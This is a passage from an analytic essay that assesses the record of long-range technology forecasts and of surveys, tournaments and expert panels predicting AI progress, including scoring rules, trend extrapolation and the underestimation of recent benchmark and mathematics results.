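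Mullins found almost the same success rate at every distance: 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11–20 years and 36% for more than 20. But the scoring rule allows more error on longer forecasts, with a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an eighteen-year window for a thirty-year one. The similar rates therefore don't mean that people can date distant events as precisely as near ones.

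The study also concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but Mullins could measure timing errors only for events that had happened, which left 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Some of the other 187 were about quantities such as national income, where an error is not early or late. The rest were about events that had not happened, and leaving them out hides the forecasts that were much too early. Similarly, in the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, scoring only the products that had already failed gave the wrong forecaster the better score.

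The bias is easiest to see in the 58 expert forecasts, nearly all from a 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Thirty-nine of the events had not happened by 2018, when nearly all of them were at least 18 years overdue, so most of the experts' dates were too early. The other 19 had happened, on average six years sooner than the experts expected, and someone who looked only at these would conclude that experts are too cautious. A few of these apparent successes are also doubtful. For example, the RAND panel expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

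### Experts against trends

Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The follow-up supports only the claim about quantitative methods. About 49% of forecasts from quantitative trends came true within the time allowed, compared with 17% of forecasts from experts. Events forecast from trends were also more likely to have happened at all (67% compared with 33%).

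This comparison between methods is unfair because the expert forecasts came almost entirely from one report, while the trend forecasts came from NASA and from United Nations projections of quantities such as city populations. Populations change slowly, and NASA could help make its own forecasts about space come true. OpenAI can likewise help meet its own March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher.

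Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. This is wrong for the experts, who succeeded 17% of the time. The statistical test showed only that their shortfall could be due to chance. Scenarios, at 31%, and computer models, at 38%, clearly beat random guessing.

Energy costs allow a better comparison, because experts and statistical models have forecast costs for the same technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, checked both kinds of forecast against the actual costs of six technologies in 2019. The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. Both methods underestimated how quickly almost every technology would improve.

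Even a correct trend gives an imprecise date. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady decline with random shocks. If the shocks have standard deviation K and the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the true rate of decline. Suppose a cost falls by 10% a year on average, with shocks of 0.15, and a forecaster uses 15 years of data to look 15 years ahead. The standard deviation is 0.82, which corresponds to a forecast about 2.3 times too high or too low. A cost falling by 10% a year takes nearly eight years to change by that much, so even a forecaster who used the right model would be unsure by about eight years either way when the cost would reach a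 given level.

### How a futurist scores both 86% and 7%

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and his supporters often cite his record. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions since the 1990s were correct and another 12 were off by only a year or two, an accuracy of 86%. The software engineer Dan Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited, reading each prediction as written, and counted 4 of 59 as right, or 7%.

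Volunteers rated predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999, some about 2009 and some about 2019, on a scale from "true" through "weakly true" to "false". Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, and Luu report that the share counted as correct ranges from 3% to about half, depending on the predictions and the counting rule.

| Predictions | Rule | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 147 since the 1990s | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
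| Made in 1999 about 2009 | True or weakly true, leaving out undecided | about half |
| 105 made in 1999 about 2019 | True or weakly true, leaving out undecided | roughly a quarter |
| The same 105 | Share of all votes that were "true" | 12% |
| The same 105 | Average vote rounds to "true" | 3% |
| 59 on Wikipedia's list | True exactly as written | 7% |

Three rows use the same votes on the same 105 predictions, and their results range from 3% to about 25%. Luu rightly rejects the 12% figure because volunteers skipped many questions, so a share of votes isn't a share of predictions. But his own 3% is too harsh, because a few negative votes can pull down the average of a prediction that most people thought was true. All three figures are far below 86%.

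Karnofsky was a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, and he wanted to know whether it is hopeless to forecast decades ahead. He picked the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century to avoid choosing people who were famous for being right. He then commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade predictions from their non-fiction. Arb searched about a third of it and marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky left the ambiguous group out of his percentages. The last two columns include it.

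| Writer | Right | Ambiguous or near miss | Wrong | Karnofsky's figure | Ambiguous counted as wrong | Ambiguous counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 14 | 29 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 48 | 148 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 7 | 41 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

These results are much less sensitive to the rule than Kurzweil's, and Heinlein comes last in every column. But graders also have to decide what the writer meant. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door" and would be yours "when you pay for it". He was wrong if he meant commercial flights, but he has a better case if he meant that engineers could do it once a government paid.

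Even the number of predictions in a text is unclear. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had AI models repeat Arb's grading exercise on a newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's o1 found between 12 and 17 predictions in it, depending on the run. In a typical run, ten of the predictions o1 found matched ones Arb had found, and o1 gave seven of those the same grade as Arb. Where the models and Arb disagreed, the models were usually stricter.

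Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, meaning how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. Asimov got 48% of his difficult predictions right and Clarke 58%, both slightly better than their overall rates. This is odd, since surprising predictions should fail more often. The raters may have been influenced by knowing what happened, or the two writers may have foreseen more than their contemporaries did. Heinlein got 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right.

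Karnofsky concludes that thoughtful people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, and that this is good enough to take forecasts about advanced AI seriously. He adds that modern forecasters put in far more work and state probabilities. Luu replies that Arb accepted statements that something "may well" happen, which can't be false. He also argues that a probability helps only if it comes from a real understanding of the subject, and that Kurzweil's few hits do little to support his bolder ideas because they were mostly safe bets, such as that there would be no giant economic collapse.

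Arb's results are good evidence that people can make some useful predictions about technology 30 years ahead. But they are almost no evidence of how well people predict timing, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb filled in an average one.

### The case against learning from old forecasts

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser reported that he had looked for lessons in old forecasts and found few. He also found it hard to learn from the Mullins study, which he had commissioned. Vague wording is part of the problem. For example, the 1964 RAND report predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. A 1972 forecast of a carbon dioxide level of 380 parts per million in 2000 is easy to check, and the true figure was about 370.

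Missing probabilities are a more serious problem, because a forecaster who gets half of their predictions right is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but very poorly calibrated if they were 90% confident. Old forecasts also usually lack a baseline, such as a poll of informed people from the same year, and Muehlhauser doesn't find the random guess in the Mullins study a convincing substitute. He adds that most old forecasters had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their work, and that people who have studied calibration since then may do better.

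Karnofsky answers that a reader can look through the predictions and judge how hard they were, though he concedes that other readers may judge differently. He also notes that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident but still got nearly half of a bold list right, and that a modern forecaster could make equally bold predictions with lower probabilities. Kott and Perconti are more optimistic and think their result shows that long-range forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending. But without a baseline, a score of 76% can't show that the forecasters knew more than other readers of defence magazines.

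Muehlhauser's objections are convincing about forecasting skill, because none of the hit rates can show that one person or method is better than another. They matter less for timing errors, because it is possible to see that most of the RAND panel's dates were too early without knowing how confident the panel was.

### Probabilities checked after 25 years

One set of long-range forecasts avoids most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists to estimate the probability that various countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

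Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell the further ahead the forecasts looked, and it fell faster on borders, where specialists had shown no advantage even in the short run. This suggests that if someone's expertise in AI doesn't help them answer questions about next year, there is little reason to trust it on questions about 2045.

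The evidence is thin. Tetlock and colleagues say that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think. A single event could also have changed the result. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The researchers also chose events that are rare but not too rare, with 5–25% of cases changing over 25 years, whereas automated AI research has no such record of past cases.

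The study also describes a mistake that matters for any timeline. People tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%

Someone who reasons carelessly may stay near 1%, or add up the yearly chances and reach 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives automated AI research a 20% chance in the next five years, and the same chance in each later five-year period if it hasn't happened yet. The total chance should then be 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. A forecaster who says 20%, 25% and 30% for five, ten and 25 years must believe that the chance per period drops sharply after the first five years. That may be reasonable, for example if growth in computing power is about to slow, but the forecaster should be able to explain why.

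### Dates for human-level AI since the 1950s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same year the British mathematician I. J. Good discussed an "ultraintelligent machine", which would surpass people at every intellectual activity and could therefore design better machines than they can. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. His forecast resembles a modern timeline because it implies a median no later than 2000, which by the end of 2026 was at least 26 years too early.

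Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions, made from 1950 onward, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to everyone else's, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open.

Human-level AI has not arrived, so every predicted arrival date that has passed was wrong, and every later one is still open. These failures show that many people expected AI too early, but they don't show that such predictions are worthless, or whether the people who gave later dates were any better at forecasting.

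It is not always a mistake to keep forecasting that a technology will arrive "in twenty years". Someone who thinks there is a 3.4% chance each year has a median of about twenty years, and if nothing happens, the median next year will again be twenty years away. But the chance of waiting 60 years without success would be only one in eight, so such a forecaster should gradually have lowered the yearly chance unless there was news of progress. Kurzweil's forecasts about life expectancy are harder to defend. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year, and by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years in the 15 years since his first forecast.

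Forecasts of narrower AI milestones have been both too early and too late. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 39 years later. Kurzweil correctly predicted in 1990 that it would happen by 2000. He also expected a typewriter that took dictation by 1985, but Luu thinks speech recognition became good enough for practical use only around 2013. Progress in Go was faster than expected. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed in 2014 that beating the top professionals might take ten years, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in two. These cases are famous because they are striking, so they can't show which error is more common. Surveys of AI researchers, which have covered many milestones at once since 2016, are better evidence on that.

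### Why computing did better, and what carries over

The forecasts about computing may have scored 80% because the field moved fast, which is a simpler explanation than that experts understood computers well. In 1967 Kahn and Wiener predicted great change almost everywhere, and it came in computing. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, notes that someone who had projected past progress forward from 1966 would have expected too much from new materials, transport and medicines, and too little only from electronics. Anyone who predicted that every advance would happen would have done best in computing without knowing anything special about it.

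The numerical forecasts support this explanation. In 1968 the electronics company RCA forecast that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. By 1989 it had about 45 million, some 200 times as many. A judge would mark the prediction "pervasive business use of computers" as right, although the people who expected it may have had no idea how widespread it would become. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives mobile telephony as another technology that surprised even some of its promoters.

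It also helped that the basic inventions already existed. Engineers had working computers, lasers and communications satellites in 1967, and the best-graded forecasts required them to become cheaper and more common. The forecast of human hibernation failed because nobody knew how to make a person hibernate. Other forecasts failed because people didn't want the result. Kay mentions automated grocery stores, which were technically possible but unpopular. Automated AI research looks more like the successes in both respects. AI systems already write code and run experiments, and the companies that build them badly want them to do more. It is unclear whether skills such as choosing good experiments will come from improving today's systems or will need a new idea.

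A forecaster can get a trend right and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Luu says the British futurist Patrick Dixon correctly expected in 1998 that phone lines would get cheaper, and inferred that homes would have many of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead. Similarly, METR's time horizon could keep doubling on schedule while the date of automated AI research depends on something else, such as computing power for experiments.

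Old forecasts of new inventions and human-level AI were often much too early, while forecasts of costs and quantities in fast-moving technologies were often too cautious. A forecast for automated AI research belongs partly to both groups, so the record doesn't justify adding a fixed number of years to today's dates. It is a better guide to how wide the range of dates should be than to whether the range should move earlier or later. Among the events in the Mullins study that did happen, the average miss was about five years for models and trends and ten for experts, mostly on forecasts more than twenty years ahead. Counting the events that never happened would make those errors larger.

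Many of the dates people now give are much closer than that. Fye and colleagues found that 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead met the 30% rule, compared with 14% of longer ones. But the rule is very strict for near dates. A forecast made at the start of 2026 for the start of 2028 would have to be right to within about seven months. If AI forecasts did no better than the shorter-range forecasts in that study, more than half would miss, and a forecaster who names 2028 should still give a good deal of probability to the 2030s.

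## How surveys and tournaments did on AI progress

Since 2016, several organisations have asked large groups fixed questions about AI and recorded numerical answers, which most older forecasts lacked. Enough of these questions have resolved to show a pattern. Most groups underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, coding and language. They expected too much of robots and game-playing systems, and they were about right that AI would not yet transform the economy.

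### The 2016 survey, scored in 2023

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of them answered. The survey included 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python programs and beating the best players of the video game StarCraft. For each task, researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

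These answers don't directly give a probability for the day they are scored. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts usually fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. As a shortcut, a grader who scored the 2016 answers in February 2023 took the median date for each of the three probabilities on each task. The grader credited the forecast with the highest probability whose date fell within 5.5 years of the survey, or with 10% if none did. The grader then gave laboratories one more year to do the task, because of the definition of "feasible".

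| Probability after 5.5 years | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The experts' Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Rounding made little difference to the score, even though it counts a task with a 10% date of five years and a 50% date of ten years as only 10% likely. Drawing straight lines between the three dates instead gives a score of 0.22. The probabilities then add up to about nine expected successes, against ten actual ones, so the experts were right about the overall pace.

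The experts were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would succeed, and gave each a 31% chance, would have matched their score of 0.21. Of the eight tasks the experts gave at least a 50% chance, half had happened, compared with a quarter of the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. AI moved faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Because AI research depends heavily on writing code and not on robotics tasks such as folding laundry, the experts' accuracy on the overall pace gives less reason than it seems to trust their forecasts of when AI research will be automated.

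Some of the tasks that AI hadn't done by the predicted date may have been feasible all along. The experts thought AI would probably beat the best players of Angry Birds, a mobile phone game, by 2020. It hadn't by 2023, probably because no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

The wording of a question also affects the score. When AI Impacts asked by what date AI would have a 50% chance of writing a Top 40 song, the median answer was ten years away. When it asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. If AI writes such a song within ten years, the first answer earns a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.53. AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that it keeps every version of each question in later surveys because of this sensitivity.

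### The 2022 survey and ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked 738 researchers about the same 32 tasks as in the 2016 survey. Most of them had not taken part before. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the two surveys a year later, using the median date for each task. He counted six tasks from the 2016 survey that AI had done earlier than expected and six that were late. For the 2022 survey, he counted nine early and none late. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed, could do five tasks that the median researcher had predicted were four to ten years away.

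Part of the contrast comes from when Alexander counted. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no task could have been late in 2023. Only early arrivals were visible, just as only early product failures were visible in the simulation by Taggart and colleagues.

The five ChatGPT tasks are better evidence of a mistake. If a forecaster thinks a task has the same chance of being achieved each year, and puts the median five years away, the chance in the first three months is about 3%. With nearly thirty tasks still open, such a forecaster would expect about one success in that time. Five would be very unlikely if the tasks were independent, but a single product did all of them, so they are not five separate mistakes.

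Researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done, which is harder to excuse. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading poker professionals, including a World Series champion. Yet in 2022 the median researcher expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. The survey's format may have misled people, since they don't expect a question about the future to be about something that has already happened. But they gave similar answers for the ChatGPT tasks, which AI had not yet done when they answered.

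Alexander suspects that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current year is. If researchers did only this, the median dates should have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, whereas specific dates should have stayed the same unless there was news. The median dates moved three years later. This explains why an answer like "five to ten years" could be about right for many language tasks in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. It also suggests that luck contributed to the good score in 2016.

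Alexander's grading shows how much such counts depend on the judge. He counted transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as done when he graded the 2016 survey, but not when he graded the 2022 one. The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), so those forecasts can be tested soon.

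### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

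By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

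Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the outcome that occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
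| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four depended on how fast large language models improved, and if they amount to one event, the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1.

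The experts' lead may also come from a general optimism about technology rather than from knowing more about AI. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters on climate technology, which made them less accurate there. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions these errors roughly cancelled out, so the overall tie is weak evidence about who is better at forecasting AI.

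Smaller contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, showed the same weakness earlier. From 2021 to 2023, participants forecast how well AI would do on benchmarks such as MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the true scores fell in "the far right tail" of their forecasts. After a year of feedback, the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters, despite their good record in geopolitical forecasting, still forecast too little progress.

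### Two crowds that follow AI

Some forecasters on AI-focused websites did better, though not on everything. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a prize tournament of 111 questions on AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. For each question, he found the percentile of the crowd's forecast where the true answer fell. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100.

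The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. Over all the questions, the errors in opposite directions cancelled out, much as in the 2016 survey. Some of the overestimates matter little for AI. For example, the questions on computing included the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

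The crowd was also not very accurate. About 70% of its forecasts beat a flat curve over the question's range. Its average log score, where higher is better, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all Metaculus questions of this type. Evidently, either the prizes didn't make up for the difficulty of the subject or the questions attracted less effort.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 forecasters about AI progress in 2025. It recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

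| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
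| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are the best results any group has had on AI benchmarks, but it helped that OpenAI announced partway through the survey that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median of the forecasts made before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the deadline. The final figure of 40% was accurate, but it includes forecasts by people who had already seen most of the jump.

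The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had said 50% each time.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry and policy specialists, economists, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP began in the summer of 2025, so few of its questions have formally resolved, but several forecasts are already too low.

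Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports a late-2025 survey in which experts forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%.

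The test had only 15 problems, though, as a reader of the Institute's post noted. The best earlier models had each solved one, GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 53% corresponds to eight. Five successes out of 15 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. With so few problems, the highest score among many models also tends to be a lucky one. Forecasters should have allowed for that, but it means the miss exaggerates the change in what AI could do.

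LEAP also asked about METR's 80% time horizon. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The survey gave 1.5 hours as the starting point. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was higher than the public's forecast and represented nearly all the progress the experts expected by December.

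Todd, a member of the panel, lists further cases. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's forecasters had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and they did so about seven months before LEAP's panellists predicted lower scores for the end of 2026. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July. Panellists were closer on the share of work tasks people would do with AI's help by the end of 2025. They mostly expected 4%, and the figure was 5.7%.

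Early results reveal underestimates more readily than overestimates. A forecast of a record score is clearly too low once AI beats it, but nobody can tell whether it is too high until the deadline. A fair count of LEAP's errors in both directions therefore isn't possible until its questions close. It is already clear that most panellists underestimated progress on FrontierMath, because the record of 94% is far above what they expected and can't fall.

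### Forecasts of famous mathematical proofs

The biggest miss was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a prize of $1 million. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median researcher expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of these, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, in the survey described in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd gives the new median as about 2054, which is about four years later than the previous forecast, after a year of rapid progress.

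Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. On 20 November, less than two years after the survey and about 27 years before its median forecast, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

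The 27-year miss is less serious than it sounds because the researchers did not rule out an early success. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies a chance of about 4% by November 2026. In a survey with dozens of questions, some events with a 4% chance should happen.

LEAP's experts seemed far more optimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. As a single yes-or-no forecast, that gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But if the yearly chance is constant, 60% by 2040 implies only about 7% by November 2026. So although the two groups' answers look very different, they imply similar probabilities for what happened. Scoring only the 2040 date would hide how surprised LEAP's experts should have been.

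The experts' forecasts differed from one another much more than the two medians did. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. If the same people also forecast AI results on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro well, that would be some evidence of skill, though all three results depend on AI's ability to reason through hard problems.

Scores would also depend on the resolution rules. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. It requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof clearly meets LEAP's condition of substantial help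 but may not resolve the Metaculus question.

### Did forecasters distrust the trends?

Forecasters may have underestimated progress because they expected the rising trend to flatten. Epoch AI read the reasons people gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that many had argued that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Some also thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous.

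*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people who extended the trend had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, was sceptical in 2025 because he doubted that language models could produce original insights. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its own test.

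In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat either a simple program that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. Both programs did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't show that trend-following works for AI.

The experts' and superforecasters' time-horizon forecasts matched the old trend, although progress was faster than that, so distrust can't explain them. METR had found that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months. If the 80% horizon doubled at the same rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. Both groups forecast almost exactly that, whether or not they did this calculation. A doubling time of four months would have given more than six hours.

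The revenue forecasts failed in the same way. Many of AI Digest's forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, in line with recent growth. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30 billion. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable response to the uncertainty, but it led him to underestimate progress because the faster trend continued.

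### Misreading percentages

Todd also says he misread what a small score means. If AI improves steadily, its score on a test usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. At the bottom of the curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big an improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will expect the same improvement to raise a score of 10% only to 12%.

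The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts fit this explanation. The best models had solved one problem in 15, or about 7%, and the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. That is a gain of about seven percentage points in the first year and five in each of the next four. Progress along an S-curve is better measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 7% to 14% multiplies the odds by about 2.3. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the score would reach about 81% by 2030, so the experts were predicting a sharp slowdown, perhaps without realizing it.

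But this mistake can't explain all of the error. On FrontierMath, the odds of success roughly doubled during 2025, as the best score rose from 24% to about 41%. In the first nine months of 2026, the odds grew more than twentyfold, as the best score rose to 94%. Projecting 2025's growth with the right curve would have given a score of around 55% by September 2026, which is closer than most panellists' forecasts but still far too low.

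### Are benchmarks easier than real work?

Companies can train models to do well on a benchmark, and a benchmark's tasks have clear instructions and quick feedback. Forecasters who think about how hard the real job is may therefore underestimate how fast scores will rise, even if they judge the real job correctly. The Metaculus tournament is consistent with this, because the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on the wider economic indicators. Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. AI Digest's forecasters even overestimated public concern about technology.

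Forecasters were right that GDP would not change much yet, but that was the safe answer, like the "not yet" baseline for automated AI research. Being right about GDP doesn't distinguish people who understood why the effects would be slow from people who doubted AI altogether. The measures closest to real use, such as revenue and the share of work done with AI, came out higher than expected.

Mathematics is the clearest counterexample. Mathematicians had failed to solve the Millennium problems for decades, so AI's solutions can't be the result of companies training for a test. Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new mathematics. Benchmark scores were a better guide to real research than he thought, at least in mathematics.

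It is unclear whether the same is true of AI research. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so an AI can make many attempts and keep the one that works. Testing an idea about training AI may take weeks on a large cluster, and the result may be ambiguous. Forecasters predicted results very well on RE-Bench, the benchmark in the 2025 survey that most resembles AI research. But Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's tasks are cleaner than real research, which may involve millions of lines of code. Someone who forecasts RE-Bench accurately can predict performance on short engineering problems, which are closer to the work of the Automated Coder than to that of SAR.

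### How many separate mistakes were there?
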